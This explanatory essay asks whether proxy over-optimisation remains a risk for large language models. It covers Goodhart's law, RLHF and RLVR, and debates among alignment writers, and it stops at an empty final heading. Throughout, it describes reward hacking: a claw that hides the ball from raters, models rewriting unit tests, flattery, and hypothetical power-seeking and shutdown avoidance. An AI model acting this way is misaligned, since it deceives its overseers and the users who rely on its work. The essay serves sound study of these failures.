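# Does over-optimisation of a proxy score remain a risk for large language models?

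## The worry, the training stages and three separate claims

Over-optimisation means raising a measurable quantity so far that the thing it stood for stops improving or gets worse. People use this quantity, called a proxy, in place of what they actually want, usually because they cannot measure that directly. Training adjusts large language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, in an enormous number of small steps that push several proxies up or down. An old worry about AI is that a system trained this way will keep raising its proxy long after doing so has stopped serving its purpose.

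People who know the models well disagree about whether over-optimisation is still a worry. Some point to how current models behave. Asked how to quieten a neighbour's dog, a model suggests a polite conversation rather than poison. It seems to understand the limits that the request left unstated, so it seems unlikely to pursue a score to absurd lengths. Others reply that developers produced this considerate manner by training models against scores, and that being considerate was one of the things that scored well. Much of the disagreement comes from treating several claims as one when they need different evidence.

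### Paperclips and money supply

The best-known version of the worry is a thought experiment in Bostrom (2003), *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in designing the goal system of a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field. Its only goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. The machine resists any attempt to change that goal, and it turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Nobody in the story is malicious and paperclips are harmless, but making as many as possible does damage because every other use of matter competes with paperclips and the goal gives those uses no weight.

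In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that an obvious repair, giving the machine a target number, might not make it stop. A reasonable machine with the goal of making one million paperclips would never become completely certain that it had succeeded. In an invented example, the machine has counted its million and is 99.99 per cent sure of the count, and another round of checking and repair would raise this to 99.999 per cent. If success is worth 1 and nothing else is worth anything, another round is worth 0.00009 more than stopping, so the machine carries on and builds whatever helps it count. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group digest of the same chapter, makes the argument with a goal of only ten paperclips.

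The figures also show that the argument depends on further rounds carrying little or no penalty. With a penalty of 0.001 for each further round, the machine stops at once. Bostrom allowed for this by exempting machines with a special kind of motivation, or with goals that penalise strategies whose effects reach too widely.

Bostrom chose paperclips for this story because they are arbitrary, so they are not a proxy for anything. *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum much concerned with AI risk, connects the story to proxies through an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A machine that maximises smiles, as a stand-in for human happiness, could reach its goal by rearranging people's faces. Even so, the story begins with a machine that already has a definite goal. Bostrom argued that such a machine would keep its goal, but wrote that the argument applies to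 one with a clearly identified top goal. Nobody writes a top goal into a language model. The thought experiment describes what unlimited pursuit of a goal would lead to, but doesn't establish whether training produces anything that pursues a number without limit.

The point about proxies comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began using the money supply to guide their efforts to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relationship with incomes, and so with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person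 account reposted by a central-banking blog, he describes this as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern and is broader than what Goodhart said. *goodhart as epistemologist* points out that he was not arguing against targets in general.

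In England, for example, the government set a target that every patient should be offered an appointment with a general practitioner within two working days. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, report the complaint that many practices met the target by refusing to book appointments more than two days ahead. In one survey, 30 per cent of patients said they could not book an appointment three or more working days in advance. Refusing these bookings helped practices meet the target but left patients who wanted to arrange a visit for the following week worse off than before.

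The same article records large reported gains elsewhere. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent over four hours in accident and emergency departments; by the spring of 2004, under a target, 5.3 per cent did. So pressure on a proxy is not by itself evidence of harm, but a good figure alone does not show that harm is absent. Bevan and Hood list four possibilities when an organisation reports that it has met a target: all is well; the organisation has neglected whatever nobody measured; it has met the target in a way that defeats the target's purpose; or someone has fudged the data. A rising score in an AI training run leaves much the same possibilities open.

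*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) attributes Goodhart's collapse to people changing their behaviour once they realise that their own figures will be used to control them. The manager of a surgery knows what the target is, whereas training can push a language model towards its proxy even if the model has no knowledge that the proxy exists. This difference matters for everything below.

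### How developers make a chat model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, developers run the network, score its output, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the score. They train current chat models in roughly four stages, which they may repeat or mix.

During **pretraining**, the network goes through a vast body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program computes the next-token loss, which is the penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. No person judges anything at this stage. The resulting model continues text of almost any kind, helpful or not.

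**Fine-tuning on example answers.** Developers collect questions and good answers, written by people or drafted by another model. They then train the network with the same next-token loss, now computed on the answers. This makes the network more likely to answer a question as the examples do, rather than, say, follow it with more questions as an exam paper would.

In **reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)**, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these preferences as a score. The chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's.

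The score in RLHF can differ from what people want in two ways: the reward model only approximates the raters' judgement, and the raters can judge only what they see. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an early experiment that shows the second problem. Researchers used human feedback to train a system to grab a ball with a claw. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grasp, and the raters rewarded it.

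In **reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)**, developers give the model tasks whose results a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or software with unit tests (small programs that check whether the code does what it should). The program returns a score, often simply pass or fail. The update makes the whole sequence of steps that led to a pass more probable, including any bad steps. If the program checks only the result, a pass achieved by cheating gets the same score as an honest one, and models do sometimes cheat.

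RLHF and RLVR have the same basic structure. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook that runs from the basics to reasoning models, treats preference rewards and verifier-based objectives as extensions of a single notation. The two methods differ in the grader, which is whatever assigns the score: a person, a reward model, a test suite or another language model.

In pretraining and fine-tuning on examples, the network only learns to match existing text. In RLHF and RLVR, the model produces its own attempts, and the update strengthens whatever scored well, including methods that no designer thought of. Getting a high score by such a method is called reward hacking. One would therefore expect the clearest cases of over-optimisation in the two reinforcement stages, though the pretraining loss is also a proxy.

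### Three claims

*The training claim* is that training pushes language models past the point where their proxy tracks what people want. Suppose, for example, that raters slightly prefer answers that agree with them. The reward model learns this preference, each update makes agreement a little more probable, and after enough rounds the chat model praises a hopeless business plan because its author is fond of it. This takes only statistics and arithmetic. The model need not represent a rater, a score or the fact that it was ever in training. Selection can have similar effects on things that have no aims, as when breeders selected tomatoes for firmness and colour and ended up with fruit that had little taste.

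*The motive claim* goes further: such training makes the model itself seek the score or the grader's approval. The word "seek" should mean something that one could in principle observe. A reward-seeking model chooses its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards, so its behaviour should change when that belief changes. Convince it that today's grader marks flattery down, and it turns blunt. A model with a mere habit of flattery has no such reason to change. (Real tests need more care than this, because an obedient model might take the news about the grader as a request for bluntness.)

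Ngo and colleagues use a related idea, planning towards internally represented goals. A system does this if it consistently picks behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favours. They consider it an open question how far existing networks of the relevant kind do this. They also report that a 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 85 per cent of a set of hard questions on topics such as its own architecture and training. A system seeking a high score would need such knowledge, but having it is not evidence of seeking the score, since a person can know exactly how an exam is marked and still care about the subject.

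Training can also teach a system to pursue something other than the score or its designers' goal. Ngo and colleagues cite a toy world in which a system earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. Keys were scarce during training, and when the experimenters later made them plentiful, the system competently collected far more keys than it had boxes to open. It had learned to pursue keys, which had accompanied reward during training. So even if the motive claim is false of language models, they may still lack the aims their developers intended.

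*The extremity claim* is that the model would pursue the score or the approval without limit and at grave cost to everything else, as in the paperclip story. The motive claim could be true of a model without this one being true. Suppose a model has to repair a program, finds that the grader only checks whether the tests pass, and rewrites the tests. Its goal is to pass, as the motive claim says, but that goal doesn't extend to the next task or to taking over the data centre.

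Bostrom's argument about the million paperclips is the standard reply, and it shows that a system with a modest target won't necessarily behave modestly. But the argument holds only if the model has more than a wish for a good score. Its aim must outlast the task, it must value a slight gain in certainty above any downside, and it must be able to act on a large scale. Ngo and colleagues argue that far more capable future systems trained by pretraining and RLHF would likely develop broad, misaligned goals, and would gather resources and avoid shutdown to achieve them. They present this as a hypothesis about the coming decades and urge caution in reasoning about things that nobody has yet clearly observed.

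The extremity claim presupposes the motive claim, and neither follows from the training claim. A flattering chatbot is therefore weak evidence for a paperclip-style catastrophe, and the lack of any catastrophe is equally weak evidence that training does not distort the models.

For each claim, the question is whether it describes a *live risk*, meaning a failure that occurs in systems now trained or that present methods make likely. Documented cases in current models are enough to show that a risk is live. A failure that nobody has yet seen also counts if there is reason to expect it from the four training stages as developers run them today, but not if it depends on a differently built system. Severity is not part of the definition, so a live risk can be as small as a chatbot's undeserved praise for a poem, and a potentially ruinous failure may not be live.

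## The argument that reasonable-sounding models have outgrown the worry

People who think the worry is out of date usually start from the experience of asking a language model for something and getting roughly what they meant. They draw three different conclusions from this. The first is that language models understand people, unlike the machines in old stories, which took orders literally. The second is that a system built by modelling human writing picks up roughly human aims. The third is that models have become much better at reasoning without turning into maximisers, systems that push one quantity as high as it will go. A good reply to one of these can fail to address the other two, and critics have often answered a version that their opponents weren't defending.

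### Machines that take orders literally

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes a typical literal-minded machine, an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump that brings about whichever future scores highest on a function its user has defined. The user's elderly mother is in a burning building, and he wishes for her to be further from its centre. Throwing her out of the building would grant the wish, because he forgot to add that she should arrive alive and unhurt. The device also has a Regret Button, and any future in which the user presses it gets a hugely negative score. Leaving the button unpressed was a proxy for the user being satisfied, but it also stays unpressed if he dies, and a flaming beam crushes him before he can reach it.

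Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that such stories fit today's models badly. He recalls a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI. Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett doesn't expect language models to fail dramatically at tasks like this.

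Barnett's claim is narrower than many readers took it to be. He says MIRI's researchers expected it to be hard both to write down a function that ranks outcomes roughly as people would and to get a machine to care about that function. He thinks GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, came close to solving the first problem, since anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about good outcomes. A year later he restated the point more clearly, writing that language models not only understand instructions but usually carry them out as the user intended.

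In a 2023 essay, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini based an argument for safer AI on this ability. They discuss language agents, programs that repeatedly call a language model to plan and act, and store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. One experiment placed several such agents in a simulated town. One agent, Sam Moore, had the goal of running in a local election, and by the end of the day the whole town was talking about his chances.

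They contrast these agents with older systems. Researchers once tried to teach a system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside. The system learned to flip the red brick over, which raised the underside without stacking anything. Another system, rewarded for hitting targets along a boat race course, circled a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. A user can simply tell a language agent to "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" or "Try to win the race", and the model recognises that flipping bricks or circling a lagoon would not do this. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents "bypass" the problem of misspecified rewards. They add in the journal version that the argument doesn't require the agents to have genuine beliefs or desires, only to behave as though they did.

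They also estimate what this could do to the risk of a catastrophe in which people lose control of a very capable AI. They start from four probabilities that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed in 2021:

- 0.4 that AI systems which don't seek power are much harder to build than equally able ones that might;
- 0.65 that some systems then meet inputs that set off power-seeking;
- 0.4 that the power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses control;
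- 0.95 that this amounts to an existential catastrophe.

The product of these figures is about 10 per cent. If language agents divide the first and third figures by ten and halve the second, the product falls to about 0.05 per cent. If they only halve the first and third and reduce the second by a quarter, it falls to 1.9 per cent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer these reductions as illustrations and did not measure them. The two results differ by a factor of nearly forty, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how far a goal stated in plain English determines what the agent does.

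### Knowing what people want is not wanting it

The best-known reply to the understanding version is Rob Bensinger's essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". It argues that a machine could understand exactly what its makers intended and still pursue whatever aims they actually built into it. A MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes makes the same point about people. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for reproduction don't then find contraceptives abhorrent. They understand the process that produced them but feel no obligation to serve its purpose.

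Bensinger also argues that a machine's makers must give it aims before it is clever enough to work out what they meant better than they could themselves. They have only their own imperfect understanding to rely on, and if they get the aims wrong, the machine's later insight gives it no reason to correct them.

This is a good answer to anyone who infers that a model is safe from its understanding alone. Bostrom's paperclip story doesn't depend on a misunderstanding either. His machine could explain perceptively why its programmers would be horrified and still keep making paperclips. The story is therefore consistent with a chat model grasping the unstated limits of a request.

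Barnett's own position is harder to dismiss, because he is talking about what models do. He points out that Bensinger's genie is obedient, but follows the exact function its programmers wrote and ignores what they had in mind. Chat models don't usually treat instructions that way.

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting something as simple as which answers a person would give a thumbs-up. He said the hard part was always getting human values into a machine's preferences. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual-motion machine, which would be useful if anyone could build the machine but give no reason to think anyone can. The comparison doesn't explain why a model that regularly acts on people's intentions should count as merely predicting them.

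In a language agent, the reply applies to the underlying language model. The goal in the agent's file may be clear, but the model interprets it and chooses the plan, and developers trained that model against scores, so a misspecified reward can still affect what the agent does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own examples of misspecified rewards include language models trained by RLHF, which tend to change their answers to suit what they expect the user to think. An agent built on such a model could have "Give an honest opinion of this business plan" in its file and still flatter the plan's author.

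The two philosophers consider whether a future model might develop its own goals and secretly pursue them while doing a task such as planning a Valentine's Day party. They answer that nobody tells the model its outputs are steering an agent. The model's weights also stay fixed while the agent runs, so it would have to store any long-term plan in the agent's memory, where people could read it. This is a reasonable answer for an agent built around a separately trained chat model, as agents were in 2023. It is weaker if developers use RLVR to train the model on the agent's own tasks. The model may then learn which behaviour passes in exactly that setting, and because a habit learned in training is stored in the weights, the model wouldn't need to write it in the agent's memory. The philosophers acknowledge that developers would have a reason to return to reinforcement learning if language agents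 performed worse.

### Aims learned from human writing

According to the imitation version of the argument, models come to *want* roughly what people want, so it isn't answered by the reply that knowing what people want is different from wanting it. In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, Salib and Goldstein (2025) use this version against the orthogonality thesis, the idea that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very clever system could have almost any goal. Classic arguments often went further and treated an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which leave room for humanity.

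Salib and Goldstein grant that intelligence might develop without tending towards human goals. But language models get much of their ability by imitating people, and Salib and Goldstein expect that imitation to give the models roughly human goals too. If so, a model's goals aren't drawn at random, just as a child who learns to talk in Glasgow doesn't end up with a random accent.

Imitation is also more direct in a language model than in a person, as the AI safety researcher Byrnes (2023) explains in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. People copy others because they want to, whereas a model fresh from pretraining outputs what it expects to see next, without any wish to imitate. Byrnes sees no straightforward distinction in such a model between expecting a word and wanting it, though RLHF complicates the matter. This somewhat weakens the "knows but doesn't care" reply,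 which assumes that knowing and caring are separate parts of the model. Tests are still needed to find out whether a trained model would keep acting considerately if it believed its grader rewarded something else.

The main objection to the imitation version of the argument is that human-sounding output may come from something unlike a human. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, describes the fear that training leaves a model with strange drives that happened to produce highly rewarded behaviour. In a more powerful system, or in situations far from those in training, such drives might lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith takes the concern seriously but finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky does. The system that kept collecting keys it had no use for is a small example, since its odd aim didn't show until keys became plentiful. However, that system had not learned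 from human writing, so it shows that such a mismatch is possible but not that it is likely in a language model.

Even if imitation does pass on human aims, this is only partly reassuring. The staff of the English surgeries had human aims, and they still met their target in a way that defeated its purpose. Salib and Goldstein, writing about a larger danger, point out that people are themselves a catastrophic risk to humanity, partly because they compete for scarce resources.

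Salib and Goldstein also warn that training continues after imitation. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's r1 begin as ordinary language models and then go through RLVR. They compare this with the training of AlphaZero, a system that mastered board games with strategies people sometimes found incomprehensible. They write that if imitation pushed earlier models towards human-like behaviour, reasoning models "may swerve back in the other direction".

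In May 2025 they could describe this as a recent shift. RLVR is now a standard stage of training, so their warning applies to ordinary chat models as well as a specialised few. The imitation version of the argument is most convincing as a claim about where a model starts. It can't show how far reinforcement learning then moves the model, because that depends on the behaviour the later scores reward.

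### Better reasoning without maximising

The behaviour version of the argument relies on how models act, so it needs no theory of where their aims come from. Salib and Goldstein say that if the classic argument were right, large gains in reasoning should have come with a tendency to maximise. Instead, the latest models reason very well and "do not appear to be maximizers of any kind". For example, it is hard to imagine GPT-5 fetching paperclips for a user and then consuming the world's resources to keep recounting them.

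They also cite the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who examined instrumental convergence in 2024. This is the claim that very different AIs would tend to adopt some of the same means, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. Gallow found some truth in it but thought that people who call catastrophe the default outcome vastly overstate the case.

The absence of maximisers counts against anyone who expected better reasoning alone to produce them, but how much it counts depends on how the models improved. Salib and Goldstein attribute most of the gains to imitation, but they think the gains from the models' second phase of training could bring back stranger behaviour. Good behaviour in a model that mostly imitates is weak evidence about how it will behave after a great deal of RLVR.

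The observation also bears mainly on the extremity claim, since a model can hack its reward on one task without being a maximiser.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope go further, giving reasons to expect good behaviour to last. Their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent. Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, quotes their reasons at length. They argue that AI developers can inspect and change every weight in a network, whereas parents and teachers can only influence a child's brain from outside. Developers can also repeat an experiment many times, resetting the model's memory between runs so that it can't adapt to them. And if a model were secretly planning to kill someone, Belrose and Pope expect gradient descent, the procedure that nudges the weights towards a better score, to dismantle the circuitry behind the plan and reuse it for something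 that improves performance.

Byrnes replies that seeing every weight is different from understanding the model. Satisfactorily explaining why a model reliably answers "apple" rather than "banana" might take decades. People can also harbour a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it, so learning doesn't remove hidden aims in every kind of system. His main objection is that the essay applies only to AI trained much as today's language models are, and he expects the most powerful future systems to be different. Belrose thinks instead that the case holds for a wide range of systems, as long as developers align them by optimising their weights directly.

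This dispute matters less for language models than it might seem, since Byrnes allows that many of the optimistic points, and many of the pessimistic ones, look plausible for them. A more immediate difficulty is that gradient descent reinforces whatever raises the score. A murder plot that uses capacity without raising the score should indeed tend to disappear, but flattery that raters like, or a trick that fools a test, should grow stronger. Developers do control the model, but in training they do so through the score, so a better optimiser does not fix a bad proxy.

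### How much a courteous answer proves

All three versions rely on models behaving well, so it matters how much an observer can learn from good behaviour. Suppose that, before anyone observes its behaviour, a model is equally likely to have good aims or to have merely learned that courtesy scores well. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that a model with good aims answers courteously 99 per cent of the time and the other model 95 per cent.

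After the model gives a courteous answer, the probability that it has good aims is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95), or about 51 per cent. The observer has learned almost nothing, because both models would very probably have given that answer. A rude answer would be more informative, since the model that merely learned courtesy gives one five times as often. It would lower the probability of good aims to about 17 per cent.

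Courteous answers are evidence of good aims only if a model with good aims gives them more often than a model without. If the rates are 99 and 95 per cent and each answer is an independent test, a hundred courteous answers in a row favour good aims by about 62 to 1. But training on courtesy tends to close that gap, and once both models are courteous 99 per cent of the time, even a million courteous answers leave the odds unchanged.

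The same courtesy is strong evidence that a model has some grasp of human meaning. A machine without it might give a suitably courteous answer only 1 per cent of the time (again an invented figure). If this machine and the model with good aims start out equally likely, a single courteous answer raises the probability of good aims to 99 per cent. Comparing the machine with a model that merely learned courtesy gives almost exactly the same result. So Barnett and others have good reason to treat the behaviour of current models as evidence against the literal-minded genie, but that evidence barely distinguishes a model with good aims from one that has learned what scores well.

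## What next-token loss rewards

A courteous answer may show only what scored well in training, so the argument depends on what each stage of training scores. In pretraining, the score is next-token loss. Developers reduce this loss as far as they can afford to but, unusually for a proxy, it is lowest when the model gives each token a probability equal to how often it occurs, and it rises if the predictions are more extreme than that.

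### A score with a floor

Suppose a model gives probability q(x) to the token x, and x turns out to come next. The penalty is −log q(x), which is zero if the model was certain of x and grows without limit as q(x) approaches zero. If x really follows such a passage with probability p(x), the average penalty is the cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) log p(x) splits this into two parts:

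H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The part before the plus sign is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is. It doesn't contain q, so no change to the model can reduce it. The rest is the KL divergence from the text to the model, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p for every token. The loss therefore can't fall below the entropy of the text, and a model reaches that minimum only by matching the true frequencies.

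In an invented example, "She put the kettle on the" continues with "stove" 70 per cent of the time, "hob" 20 per cent and "table" 10 per cent. The losses below are in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms.

| Probabilities for "stove", "hob", "table" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 (the true frequencies) | 0.80 |
| one third each | 1.10 |
| 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 1.60 |
| 0.999, 0.0005, 0.0005 | 2.28 |

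A model that assigns nearly all its probability to "stove" has a higher average loss than one that has learned nothing about kettles. It saves about a third of a nat when "stove" follows, but loses 5.3 nats the other 30 per cent of the time.

Individual training steps show why the model settles at the true frequencies. A passage that continues with "stove" raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − q, where q is the probability the model gives "stove", and a passage that continues differently lowers it in proportion to q. If "stove" follows 70% of the time, the two effects balance at q = 0.7, since 0.7 × 0.3 equals 0.3 × 0.7. At q = 0.99 the increase averages 0.007 and the decrease 0.297, so training reduces the model's overconfidence.

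This depends on the logarithm. If developers instead scored the model by the probability it gave the correct token, matching the true frequencies would score 0.54 on average, while complete certainty about "stove" would score 0.70. That score also measures prediction, but it rewards putting all the probability on the most likely token.

The entropy floor on the loss applies to text in general, but developers have only a sample of it. A sentence that occurs once in the sample has only one continuation there, so a large network that trains on the same text many times can memorise it and push the loss on that sample below the entropy. Its loss on new text then rises. This is over-optimisation, but developers can detect it by measuring the loss on text they have held back from training.

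### No reward for steering

The training text exists before pretraining starts. If the network gives "stove" a probability of 0.99 and the text has "hob", the program computes the penalty and continues from "hob". The network's guess never enters the text, so the network can't use it to make later tokens easier to predict.

Similarly, a weather forecaster can't make the weather easier to predict, so they can improve their record only by making better forecasts. The paperclip machine, by contrast, could raise its count by acting on the world.

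### Faithful copies of human error

The loss measures how well a model predicts text, whether or not the text is true or good for the reader. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and 60 per cent of the passages that address it give the wrong one. A model that has learned nothing about the question might be right half the time, while a model with the lowest possible loss is right only 40 per cent of the time. Lowering the loss therefore makes the answers to this question worse, although the model's error rate does not rise above the human one.

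In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call this kind of copying "garbage in, garbage out". They cite several studies in which language models repeated errors from their training data, and note that later training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Next-token loss rewards flattery only to the extent that the training text contains it. If most replies to weak poems on a fan forum are full of praise, the best prediction for the next reply is praise, while on a site for savage reviews it is a savage review. Pretraining therefore gives a model the ability to flatter and a tendency to do so where people do.

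### Searching for the most probable text

A program turns a model's probabilities into text, a step known as decoding. The misconception above appears 60 per cent of the time if the program draws each token at random according to those probabilities, and every time if it always takes the most likely answer. Two experiments from 2019 show what happens when a program tries hard to find the most likely output, which seems a sensible goal if probability is a good proxy for quality.

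Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, continue the openings of 5,000 web pages. When the model always chose the most likely next token, 73.66 per cent of the texts ended in a loop, with the same phrase at least three times in a row, compared with 0.28 per cent of human texts. Beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations to find a more probable whole, still produced loops in 28.94 per cent of texts. Given a story about English-speaking unicorns, the model using beam search wrote the name of a Mexican university over and over. The loops continued because each repetition of a phrase made the next more probable.

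The model assigned these loops a far higher probability than human writing. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token, was 1.50 for the text built by always picking the most likely next token and 12.38 for the human text. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that the difference arises because people avoid stating the obvious, so their text rarely stays predictable for long.

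A biased coin shows that even a perfect model would have this problem. If a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, searching a perfect model of it for the most probable sequence of 100 tosses would return 100 heads. But that sequence has a probability of about 3 in 10 million billion, and nearly every real sequence contains somewhere around 30 tails.

Sampling from the full distribution avoided the loops but often produced nonsense, because the many unlikely tokens together gave a sizeable chance of picking a bad one. Holtzman and colleagues got much closer to human text by sampling only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 95 per cent. The resulting texts had a perplexity of 13.13, and 0.36 per cent of them ended in loops.

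The other experiment concerns translation programs, which normally search only some of the possible translations and so often miss the one their model rates highest. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used a search that was certain to find it on 2,169 sentences from an English-German test set. For 51.8 per cent of the sentences, the model's top-rated translation was empty. BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, fell from 30.3 with ordinary beam search to 2.1 with their search.

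A translation model can give an empty output a higher probability than a good translation. Suppose, for illustration, that a good translation has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.6. The whole translation then has a probability of only about 0.00004, because each token multiplies the total by 0.6. If the model gives the empty translation a probability of 0.0001, the empty translation is more probable. This error adds only about 0.0001 nats to the loss, so training does little to remove it, but an exact search for the most probable output will return the empty translation every time.

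Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) blame the training objective because it makes the model assign too much probability to repeats and common words. They changed the training and reduced repetition without making the model worse at prediction. However, the coin example shows that better probabilities alone wouldn't make the most probable text good. Searching for the most probable text also favours outputs whose probability the model has overestimated.

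These rates describe old systems, and a larger translation model in Stahlberg and Byrne's tests scored the empty translation highest for only 25.8 per cent of sentences. The two cases are still the clearest examples of over-optimisation involving a purely predictive model. In both, the damage came from the program that searched for high-probability outputs after training.

### Why pretrained models make things up

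Hallucinations are plausible falsehoods that a model states confidently. Kalai and colleagues trace some of them to pretraining and some to how people score models afterwards.

A model can't work out a stranger's birthday if the training text never mentions it, but it has learned from other biographies that a date follows "was born on". Its best prediction gives every day of the year equal probability, so a program that samples from it gives a false date 364 times in 365. This happens even if every sentence in the training text is true.

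To make the argument general, Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with judging them. They imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training distribution and half random plausible falsehoods, and use the model's own probabilities to sort the true from the false. They then prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid responses and |E| the number of wrong ones. A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates as likely and how often those statements actually occur. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a gap could lower its loss by scaling those probabilities up or down. If a model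 with small δ misclassifies 10 per cent of birthday statements, at least about 19 per cent of the ones it writes must be wrong.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already linked the error rate to facts that appear exactly once in the training text. The argument uses a method, dating back to Alan Turing, that estimates the chance of the next observation being new from the share of observations that have appeared only once. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20 per cent of birthdays. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because these appear many times.

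The theory doesn't explain every hallucination. Models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, but Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for them to do so, since such references tend to appear more than once in the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. *Innovation* (2026), another theoretical paper, points out that one version of the 2023 bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of facts missing from it.

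These errors come from a loss that is still above its minimum, not from over-optimisation, since a model that perfectly matched error-free text would state no falsehoods. But lowering the loss on the available text won't teach the model birthdays that the text doesn't contain. A program that answered a few questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would predict text very badly. Later training therefore has to move the model away from pure prediction to make it reliable.

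### Scores that reward guessing

The scores that developers use after pretraining often make this harder. Most benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Guessing someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for saying "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit.

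OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

In the 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues tested how this affects a simple remedy. They had four leading models answer each question twice, and withheld the answer if the two versions disagreed. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the remedy cut accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer choosing by accuracy would reject it. When the researchers subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the remedy raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52. They propose printing the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when errors are not penalised and hold back when they are. With the rule printed, the remedy improved the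 scores of all four models, whether or not errors were penalised.

Accuracy, like the appointment target in the English surgeries, affects results through people's decisions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the research, says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. But developers use the scores to choose data, methods and finished models, and those choices favour guessing.

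Other work from 2026 also partly blames later training for hallucination. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) studied models tuned to follow instructions. In 16 to 47 per cent of their hallucinations, the model had put substantial probability on the correct concept but still answered wrongly, and the share rose with model size. A missing fact can't explain these cases. The paper attributes them to instruction tuning, which concentrates a model's probability on fewer options. The overall effect of later training remains in dispute. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites evidence that human feedback makes models more truthful, but also warnings that it can reward answers that merely sound right.

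### Characters with goals

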